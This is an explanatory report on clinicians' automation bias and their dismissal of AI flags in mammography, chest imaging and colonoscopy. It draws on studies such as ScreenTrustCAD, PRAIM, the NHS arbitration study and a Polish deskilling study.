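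Coarse calcifications are often recognisably harmless, whereas a benign mass can closely resemble a cancer. This probably explains much of the difference. It also means that accepting a mark was not always automation bias, because some of these radiologists might have recalled the woman without it.

The second readers seemed more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion had come from the AI. But some of the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. It marked coarse calcifications and even normal tissue, and a radiologist could reject those marks without knowing whether the AI or a colleague had made them.

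This scepticism did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks, so they were not simply better at telling correct marks from incorrect ones.

As in the Swedish study, the correction rates come from an unusual set of cases. Of the 220 women, 85 had cancer, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison. In ordinary screening, earlier images would probably help them reject more false marks, as GEMINI's senior readers did.

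### When the software marks nothing

Radiologists can become as complacent about an unmarked image as about one tagged "normal" if they treat the lack of a mark as a result. This is a lapse in a single reading, unlike the gradual loss of skill that worries some colonoscopists.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the British experiment with reading times, used eye-tracking with 10 readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with Lunit's software. In 14 of the cases, the software had failed to mark a cancer. Median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader went from finding 10 of the 14 to finding five or six.

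In these cases, the readers also moved their eyes less, fixating on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. However, a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them.

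Surprisingly, in the 14 cases where the software had wrongly marked a healthy woman, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers recalled fewer of these women than they had without AI. The low scores on some marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram for which six of the 10 readers wanted to recall the woman when reading without AI. The software marked it with scores of 35% and 10%, and only two readers then wanted to recall her. The readers may also have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain part of the fall in sensitivity too.

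Gommers and colleagues observed similar eye movements but a better outcome. Their radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it, and spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the cancer with AI and 4.4 without. They also told cancers from healthy cases better with AI, and the area under the curve (a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Concentrating on the AI's marks is efficient if they are on the cancers but dangerous otherwise. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which the software had missed 14 of 40 cancers, so their experiment shows how badly readers can do when the AI fails but doesn't measure how often it fails.

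Radiologists may become more complacent when cancers are rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, as saying that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. If software sorts the low-scoring mammograms into a separate list, that list will contain very few cancers, and a radiologist reading it has good reason to expect each image to be normal. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers of such a list to become less sensitive and more specific.

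The MASAI trial is reassuring on this point. A single radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that screen-reading workload fell by 44%. If low scores had made the radiologists seriously careless, interval cancers should have become more common, but HealthDay reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest increase. And because the trial compared two complete ways of screening, radiologists may have missed some cancers through complacency while the AI's help on other cancers more than made up for them in the totals.

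### Do the usual remedies work?

Specialists often recommend reading the images before seeing the AI flag, along with training, confidence scores and explanations, to protect against over-reliance on AI. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from experiments on selected cases. Such experiments can show whether a measure changes readers' decisions, but not whether it prevents missed cancers in a screening service. Finding out whether reading first prevents them would take a trial that randomised services or readers to different reading orders and counted interval cancers.

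In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. He considers this the easiest protection against anchoring on the AI's answer. The veterinary experiment supports this advice when the AI is wrong, but it also shows a drawback when the AI is right. Recording the first reading at least gives clear evidence of the radiologist's independent judgment, which may matter to a jury if a patient later sues.

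Radiologists and pathologists who form an independent opinion may still abandon it when they should keep it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. In 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer with the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

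In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI result. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence had changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. When a radiologist changes her mind after seeing a flag, it therefore helps to check whether she can point to something in the image that she had missed or misjudged.

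Other designs make the reader wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Fogliato and colleagues cite studies in which such designs improved decisions and reduced reliance on AI, but took more time. Most research of this kind has tested members of the public rather than clinicians. The Radiological Society of North America reported in 2025 that Gommers's team was running further experiments to compare showing AI results immediately with showing them on request.

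All the second readers in the Hera-MI study prepared for half an hour, which included 10 practice cases and a summary of the software's common failures. Even so, they kept most false marks on masses and dismissed 13 correct marks. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the preparation helped.

However, it did randomize whether second readers were told that the first reader was an AI. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew, and in 13.6% when they did not. This is better evidence than most remedies have, although radiologists using AI in a clinic normally already know that a reading comes from an AI. How the AI is described to them may matter too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which people's over-reliance on computer prompts changed with how the researchers described and presented the prompts.

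RSNA reports that Dratsch has proposed showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Confidence scores have not been enough so far. The radiologists in the Swedish study saw them and still dropped suspicions that were correct. The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, yet the red triangle influenced them much more than the small difference in score that triggered it.

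A more ambitious approach is for the software to warn the reader when its own result is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, reports that such a system achieved a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of its negative results were correct. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often. The negative predictive value must come from a group with a much higher rate of cancer than a screening population, where more than 99% of women don't have cancer.

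**Explanations.** Most explanations in imaging are heat maps, which colour the areas that influenced the software's result. Pesapane warns that a heat map shows where the software responded but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations in a pilot study of mammography, along with attempts to change radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand. According to Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, wrong AI information led the radiologists in that study to miss 16% of cancers. That figure combines radiologists who received explanations with those who did not, but it gives little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. A heat map also can't direct a radiologist to a cancer that the software has not detected, so she still has to search the unmarked parts of the image as thoroughly as she would without AI.

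## How often correct flags are dismissed in breast screening, and why

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often clinicians dismiss correct AI flags in everyday breast screening. To get one, researchers must follow the women whose flags were dismissed, and two studies of live screening, ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM, have not yet reported those results. The best estimate comes from a British study of old mammograms, where readers overruled about 4% of the software's flags on cancers that the original screening had found, but about three-quarters of its flags on cancers that were diagnosed later.

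### Flags from AI and flags from radiologists

ScreenTrustCAD tested Lunit's software at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and the software each read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. If any of the three found something suspicious, the radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues later compared what happened to flags from different sources. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives their results, which came out in 2025:

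| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | PPV per recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel recalled about three times as many women flagged by only one radiologist as women flagged only by the software, but found about half as many cancers among them. It recalled 263 of the 1,858 women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and about nine of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 86 of the 1,886 women whom only the software had flagged, and about 19 of those recalled had cancer.

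A second radiologist's agreement also seems to have swayed the panel more than a flag from the software did. The recall rate was 14.2% when one radiologist alone flagged a mammogram, 57.2% when a second radiologist also flagged it, and 38.6% when the software also flagged it. Yet recalls after a radiologist and the software agreed were ten times as likely to find cancer as recalls after two radiologists agreed.

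This looks like under-reliance on the AI, but the PPVs could also be far apart if the panel treated AI and radiologist flags equally. Suppose the panel's only rule was to recall every woman whose chance of cancer seemed to be at least 3%. If most of the AI's flags were on obviously harmless specks and a few were on alarming masses, the panel would recall few of the women it flagged and find cancer in many of those recalled. If the radiologists' flags were mostly on vague, borderline shadows, the panel would recall many of those women and find cancer in few of them.

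A fairer test would look at the women the panel did not recall, about 1,800 from the AI-only group and 1,595 from the single-radiologist group. If more cancers later appeared in the AI-only group, the panel had probably been too sceptical of the software. These women had no further tests at the time, so Dembrower's team plans to count the interval cancers found during follow-up. The researchers acknowledge that the panel may have recalled fewer of the AI-only group because the signs were less obvious to a radiologist, rather than because it mistrusted the software.

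Screening without AI gives some idea of what the follow-up could show. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) studied 30,242 Norwegian examinations that at least one radiologist had found suspicious but a consensus discussion had dismissed. Of these women, 117 had an interval cancer and 277 had a cancer found at the next screening round, or 1.3% in total. If 1.3% of the 1,800 women in Stockholm also had cancer, that would be 23 women, compared with the 19 or so whose cancers the panel found, and the panel would have dismissed over half of the correct AI-only flags. This is only an illustration, because the AI's flags may carry a different risk from a radiologist's.

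Lunit has a commercial interest in these results because they suggest its software would find more cancers if radiologists trusted it more. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the software, and Dembrower praised the change in a company announcement in Imaging Technology News (2024).

### The alerts that radiologists rejected in PRAIM

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw after calling a mammogram normal. Eisemann and colleagues did not know how many of those women had cancer. They wrote that the rejections might have usefully limited needless recalls and overdiagnosis, or might have been missed chances to find cancers early, and they planned to investigate after two to three years of follow-up. Data collection ended in February 2023, but neither they nor the ScreenTrustCAD team appears to have published follow-up results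 yet.

The share of correct alerts that the radiologists rejected depends heavily on this missing number. Accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. If 1.3% of the rejected alerts were on women with cancer, as in the Norwegian data, the radiologists would have rejected correct alerts for 15 women, or about 7% of all correct alerts. If 5% were, they would have rejected correct alerts for 58 women, or 22%.

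The radiologists seem to have considered the alerts before dismissing them. Their median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert, compared with 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified. But some of that difference must reflect harder images, and the 99-second median covers accepted alerts as well as rejected ones.

A woman could still have further tests after a radiologist rejected an alert. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other could still send the case to the consensus conference. For the same reason, some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues write that all of them would otherwise have been missed.

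Vara, which makes the software, describes PRAIM in *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) as a study it conducted with the University of Lübeck.

### The NHS arbitration study

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and records of any cancer within 39 months, so it could show what happened to women after readers overruled the AI's flags. In the human arm, each case kept the decisions of its two original readers. In the AI arm, Google's software replaced the second reader.

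The researchers then applied each centre's own arbitration rule. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall. Twenty-two NHS readers worked in pairs to settle the resulting 8,732 cases. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the software's boxes and the first reader's opinion together.

Several of the study's authors worked at Google, which also trained the readers and chose a threshold for each centre using 10,000 of that centre's past cases. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public body, funded the work.

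| | Human arm, before → after arbitration | AI arm, before → after arbitration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about a third of the women whose cancers were found later, more than twice as many as the human arm. Arbitration removed most of that difference, leaving the AI arm with slightly more of these cancers flagged. Warren and colleagues do not consider the remaining difference notable and conclude that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

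The pairs overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. Of these women, 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. The paper's percentages imply that the software flagged about 332 of the 352 women with screen-detected cancers and about 105 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers. The pairs therefore overruled about 4% of the correct flags for screen-detected cancers and about 76% of those for interval or next-round cancers.

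The pairs also dismissed many correct flags from human readers. In the human arm, they dismissed about 59% of the interval and next-round cancers that at least one original reader had flagged, compared with about 75% in the AI arm. They also dismissed about 26 screen-detected cancers in the human arm, all of which the NHS had found when it originally screened these women. So some of the dismissals in the AI arm would probably have happened whoever had raised the flag. The higher rate in the AI arm may reflect mistrust of the AI, but the software may also have flagged fainter signs or marked the wrong place.

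### What makes a flag "correct"

Warren and colleagues counted a flag as correct if the woman had cancer, wherever the software had drawn its boxes. For 84 of the 93 women, experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the cancer's true location. Among these 84, the software had marked the wrong place in 36 women, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer along with other areas in 20. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the software had marked one of the cancers in each.

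Some of these correct flags were probably coincidences. The software flagged about 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers by chance alone.

For 36 women, the software had marked the wrong place. The readers may have judged that area correctly, and it's unclear whether recalling these women would have helped them. Extra imaging might have revealed the real cancer, but it would have started from a harmless area, and a normal result there could have reassured everyone. The 48 women whose cancer the software had marked are a better measure of missed opportunities, because the readers had a box around the cancer and decided against recall.

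The software's measured sensitivity also depends on what counts as a correct flag. For next-round cancers, it was 29% when any flag on a woman later diagnosed counted, and 15% when the flag had to mark the site of the cancer. The gap was similar for interval cancers. Flags in the wrong place may be more common in women whose mammograms are hard to read. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the American study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, reported that the software gave intermediate or high scores to 10 mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, but in seven of them it had marked a different part of the breast from the cancer.

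### Why readers dismiss correct flags

Earlier mammograms were probably one of the main reasons readers dismissed correct flags in the NHS study. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. When earlier images were available, readers said the images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the 93 women's cases (the paper's discussion section gives 71%) and in 60.0% of all arbitrated AI-arm cases. Readers therefore did not report being influenced by the images much more often when their decision was wrong.

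Neither Google's software nor the software in GEMINI examines earlier images, so a reader who sees no change over three years has some reason to dismiss a flag. But a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged, and this reasoning does not apply to every product. Vara's software includes earlier mammograms in its score when they are available, so a PRAIM radiologist could not assume that the alert was based only on the current images.

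False alarms are another likely cause. Of the 8,732 arbitrated cases, 8,148 were women without cancer, so a pair could review ten cases in a session without seeing a cancer. Twelve of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards said the software marked too many calcifications. False alarms can also appear on the same mammogram as a correct mark. Women with cancer whose flags the pairs overruled had an average of 1.27 wrong boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A reader who has just dismissed one box as a harmless calcification may take the next one less seriously.

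The software also drew boxes without showing a score or indicating whether it had detected a mass or calcifications. Warren and colleagues suggest that some readers may not have understood why it had flagged a woman for recall. They propose showing the type of abnormality and a confidence value for each box, and telling readers afterwards which flags proved to be cancer, but they did not test these changes. Telling readers the outcome seems especially useful, because a reader who dismisses a correct flag may otherwise not find out for years, if ever.

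Readers had little trust in the software. Fifteen of the 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and only one chose anything above "moderately". Readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated AI-arm cases. This doesn't show that distrust caused the dismissals, since a reader who decides a flag is wrong will naturally be dissatisfied with it. The pairs also saw the first reader's opinion alongside the boxes. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, dismissing an AI flag usually meant agreeing with a colleague who had called the mammogram normal.

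The best-known experimental evidence that radiologists rely too little on AI comes from chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for some cases and the patient's clinical history for some cases. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so. Compared with an ideal reader who combined the evidence by Bayes' rule, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also did not allow for the overlap between what they saw and what the AI detected.

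These two mistakes partly offset each other when a radiologist reads an image as normal and the AI flags it. Giving the AI too little weight makes her more likely to dismiss the flag, while ignoring the overlap makes her overestimate how strongly the flag suggests cancer, as using the general likelihood ratio did in the worked example. A high rate of dismissal would suggest that giving the AI too little weight is usually the larger mistake, but only if the flags deserved more weight.

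The mammography experiments described earlier do not show that radiologists consistently ignore AI. The same radiologist could plausibly dismiss a box on an image she considers normal and search less carefully when the AI draws no box.

### When dismissal is the better decision

Most of the dismissals in the NHS study were correct. The pairs overruled the software on 2,307 women without cancer, about 25 for every woman with cancer whose flag they overruled. The ratio is about 48 to one if the count of women with cancer includes only those whose cancer the software is known to have marked. If the pairs had recalled all of these roughly 2,400 women, at most 3.9% of the recalls could have found cancer, compared with 20.0% of recalls in the AI arm after arbitration.

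The pairs also recalled about a quarter of the women without cancer whom the software had flagged. Accepting more flags would therefore add to an already considerable number of needless recalls.

Some cancers also show no signs that a reader could recognise at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 women with interval cancers and classed 41% as truly negative. They classed 17% as clear misses and found slight but significant signs in another 22%.

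In Subelack and colleagues' study of Swiss interval cancers, the software flagged cancers with no visible abnormality no more often than it flagged healthy women, at a threshold score of 50. Among the 82 cancers that radiologists couldn't see even in hindsight, 13.4% of the screening mammograms scored 50 or more, the same share as in the manufacturer's reference group of women without breast cancer. Among the 37 cancers that radiologists could see in retrospect, the share was 51.4%. The study concludes that AI can detect cancers people can't see even in hindsight, but these figures give that conclusion little support. Correct flags seem to be most useful where there is something for the reader to find, which weakens the excuse that a dismissed flag was based on signs no human could see.

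Even a recall doesn't guarantee that doctors will find the cancer. In the same Swiss data, 15 of the 37 women with visible signs had gone for further investigation after the original screening, and doctors had found no cancer. In Norway, 59 women had an interval cancer after being recalled and given the all-clear. Some of the women whose flags the NHS readers dismissed would presumably also have been given the all-clear if they had been recalled.

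Another defence of dismissing correct flags is overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding them exposes her to surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for no benefit. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), because some cases never become invasive. In PRAIM, screening with AI found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, which accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000. The detection rate for invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Of the 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert, 61 (30%) were DCIS, compared with 19% of all the cancers in the study.

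MASAI's results leave the question open. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in that trial, compared with 5.1 with standard double reading. HealthDay's figures show that interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Together, these figures suggest that only about a fifth of the extra cancers would otherwise have become interval cancers, though the fall is too uncertain to make that fraction precise. The rest might have been found at the next screen or never caused any harm, and these figures can't show how many fall into each group.

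But many cancers that AI flagged and readers dismissed are clearly not harmless. The 28 interval cancers in the NHS study caused symptoms within about three years. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study in which AI flagged interval and future cancers that the original readers had missed. At diagnosis, 57 of 61 were invasive, compared with about two-thirds of screen-detected cancers. In a conference abstract from ESR's *Research Presentation Session*, software correctly marked 158 cancers on mammograms that radiologists had called normal the year before. Of these, 126 were invasive and 12 had spread to the lymph nodes. Both counts include only cancers that doctors later diagnosed, so they can't show how many harmless ones the software would also have found.

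The harm from a delayed diagnosis depends partly on how the cancer is eventually found. In the Norwegian data from Martiniussen and colleagues, invasive interval cancers (those found between screenings) that followed a dismissal had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes. Those found at the next screening after a dismissal had a median diameter of 14 mm, and 20% had reached the nodes, much like other cancers found at that screening. About 70% of the cancers that followed a dismissal were found at the next screening.

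A radiologist usually can't tell whether a possible cancer in a flagged area would stay harmless, and dismissing flags because an area hasn't changed or looks benign isn't designed to pick out overdiagnosed cancers. Overdiagnosis is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a flag on an area the radiologist finds suspicious, though it does justify setting a screening programme's threshold carefully and avoiding overtreatment of DCIS.

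## Responding to flags in chest imaging, colonoscopy and other cancer diagnosis

Outside breast screening, one clinician usually decides how to respond to a flag, without a second reader or an arbitration panel. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University of London, suggests that experts may see agreeing with AI as less risky than overruling it and having to defend that decision if it proves wrong. The response also depends on how much time the clinician has and how burdensome the flag is to check.

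| Setting | Who usually sees the flag | Time to respond | What checking involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray or CT | The radiologist writing the report | Until she signs the report | Another look, older images, sometimes a further scan |
| Colonoscopy | The doctor moving the camera | Seconds, while the area is in view | Washing the area, moving closer, perhaps removing a growth |
| Software run after the report | Whoever the hospital has appointed | Hours or days, while treatment may be going ahead | Reopening the scan, correcting the report, telling the treating doctor |
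| General practice | A family doctor or nurse | One appointment, or a list to work through later | Questions, an examination, blood tests or a referral |

### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray flattens the ribs, blood vessels, heart and skin into one image, so harmless structures can look like a nodule, a small round spot in the lung. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025) had an independent radiologist review the false alarms of a commercial AI program. Common causes were shadows from the nipple, breast and shoulder blade, and blood vessels seen end-on.

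A radiologist can often easily check whether a flagged spot on a chest X-ray has a harmless explanation. She can look for a matching nipple shadow on the other side, compare an older X-ray, or ask for a new one with nipple markers or with the shoulder blades moved out of the way. If doubt remains, a CT scan will usually show whether there is a nodule, but it exposes the patient to more radiation and requires another appointment.

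Overlapping bone is a familiar cause of false alarms, but it can also hide a cancer. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues show the X-ray of an 85-year-old man with a cough, which a radiologist had reported as normal. The software marked a nodule behind the left shoulder blade and ribs. Six months later, a new X-ray with the shoulder blade out of the way showed the nodule more clearly, and the man turned out to have stage 3b lung cancer.

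The software's main finding can also match the radiologist's while a second finding on its list does not appear in the report. An 84-year-old man's X-ray showed consolidation, an area where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, and the radiologist reported it without asking for follow-up imaging. The software listed consolidation first and a possible nodule second. Fifteen months later, a CT scan showed a large mass that proved to be stage IV cancer. A radiologist who saw only the first label might have thought the output confirmed her report.

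The researchers ran the software on old X-rays, so neither man's radiologist had a flag to override. The cases illustrate what a flag might have added, but they don't show how often one would have helped, because the researchers chose them for teaching.

Studies of software in daily use can leave out the flags that clinicians dismiss. *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected* examined nodules that AI had flagged on chest X-rays at a hospital where clinicians could open the results whenever they wanted. The researchers excluded about half of the patients because their results were inconclusive or there was nothing reliable to compare the flag with. They suspect that this group included patients who had refused further tests and patients whose clinicians had decided against them. Any cancers among the dismissed flags would be missing from the results.

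### Chest CT

CT shows the lungs in thin slices, which removes most of the overlap between structures seen on a chest X-ray, but it also reveals many more small spots. *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* tested detection software on 870 emergency scans that radiologists had already reported. The software made 1,862 marks on 458 scans. At least two of three expert chest radiologists agreed that 104 of the marks, about one in 18, were nodules needing follow-up. The false marks included a patch of pneumonia, a plug of mucus in a widened airway, and thickening of the lining between two lobes of the lung.

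Each marked scan had about four marks, most of them false. If a radiologist needed 10 seconds to check each mark, she would spend about 40 seconds per marked scan. Fewer than one in 18 marks would be cancer, because many nodules that need follow-up are not cancer. But ignoring all the marks would also be risky, because the emergency radiologists, reading without the software, had correctly reported only 18 nodules that needed follow-up.

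Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared AI output with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The reports were written by 18 specialist chest radiologists who could see the AI's results. The reports and the AI output agreed completely on only 104 scans (16%). On 340 scans (52%), they disagreed about a nodule that could affect the patient's care.

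These radiologists do not seem to have deferred to the AI much. A senior chest radiologist then reviewed the 546 scans on which the AI and the original report disagreed, and sided with the report in all but two. However, the reviewer could see both the report and the AI's output, and may have been inclined to trust a colleague. The study did not follow the patients to see who developed cancer, so it can't show that the radiologists were right to reject the AI's findings.

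The 340 disagreements are also not all overrides. In 180 scans, the dispute was about whether a nodule was there, but this figure combines false marks with nodules that the software missed. The other disagreements concerned a nodule's size, density or location. Some of the classifications are also puzzling. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues generally define a solid nodule as important if it measures at least 6 mm, yet their examples of important misses include nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm.

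A less specialised reader may need more help than the software can give. In *The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes*, two radiographers (staff trained mainly to take images) used detection software to read screening scans. Even with this help, they identified only 68.0% and 73.7% of the positive scans, compared with 91.1% for the study's radiologists. One or both radiographers called 61 positive scans negative. The researchers re-examined 37 of these, which contained 40 nodules, seven of which proved to be cancer. These totals don't show how many of the missed nodules the software had marked.

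### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, the doctor withdraws a camera from the bowel while the software draws boxes around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. Most of these flags help prevent cancer rather than diagnose it. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them during the procedure.

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist has only a few seconds to respond to an AI flag, but she can check it quickly by washing the area, moving the camera closer or looking again from another angle. If she dismisses the flag and moves on, there is usually no tissue sample to show whether she was right. This makes overrides hard to count, and the main studies instead measure how often endoscopists find polyps with and without AI.

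The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. At Stanford, her hospital, a three-month trial of AI found no significant difference (40.1% with AI and 41.8% without), and the unit stopped using it. Zhou also notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these tools in 2025, because the evidence on whether they prevent cancers or deaths was very uncertain.

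Endoscopists sometimes respond to flags by removing harmless polyps. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI added only nine seconds to the time taken to withdraw the camera but increased the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are generally harmless, by 39%. Removing these polyps can add laboratory costs and worry without preventing cancer. The increase also suggests that endoscopists often remove a doubtful spot when AI flags it, though it doesn't show how many flags they ignored.

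Frequent boxes can also tire doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Norwegian trial, some endoscopists found the software's sound signal especially disturbing, and false marks could be exhausting. Most endoscopists turned the software on only when they began withdrawing the camera, as the researchers had advised.

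The response seems to depend partly on experience. Less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI and 39.5% with it. Those who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies found one in 28.3% before and 26.7% with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less willing to use the software effectively. The software may also have helped them little because they were already finding most of these larger polyps.

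The software can only flag polyps that appear on the screen. Zhou's routine includes three steps that help with or without it: washing the bowel lining, fitting the scope with a device that exposes more of the lining, and examining the right side of the colon a second time.

### What happened when the AI was switched off

An endoscopist who is used to AI drawing boxes around possible polyps may search less well when no boxes appear. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that began using Olympus's polyp-detection software in late 2021. In a trial at these centres, the software was automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three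 months afterwards. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place, to give doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate includes the few patients found to have cancer.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

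Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the test. But the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The fall therefore seems to have been mostly in lower-risk adenomas, although the study was too small to rule out a change in the more dangerous ones.

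Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists came to rely on the AI and became less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance, much as readers' eyes did in the mammography studies.

The detection rate with AI switched on is difficult to explain by lost skill alone. According to Budzyń and colleagues, the same software raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier trial. A similar increase here would have taken the rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but it was 25.3%. The endoscopists' own searching may have worsened so much that the AI could not make up for it. Or something unrelated to AI, such as a change in the patients or a busier schedule, may have lowered detection whether AI was on or off.

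The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's article, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this increased workload, rather than the AI, could have affected the doctors' performance by tiring or rushing them. He also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

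Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect detection. She adds that it is unclear whether all patients in the later AI-free group were randomised to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation, since the two periods fell at different times of year.

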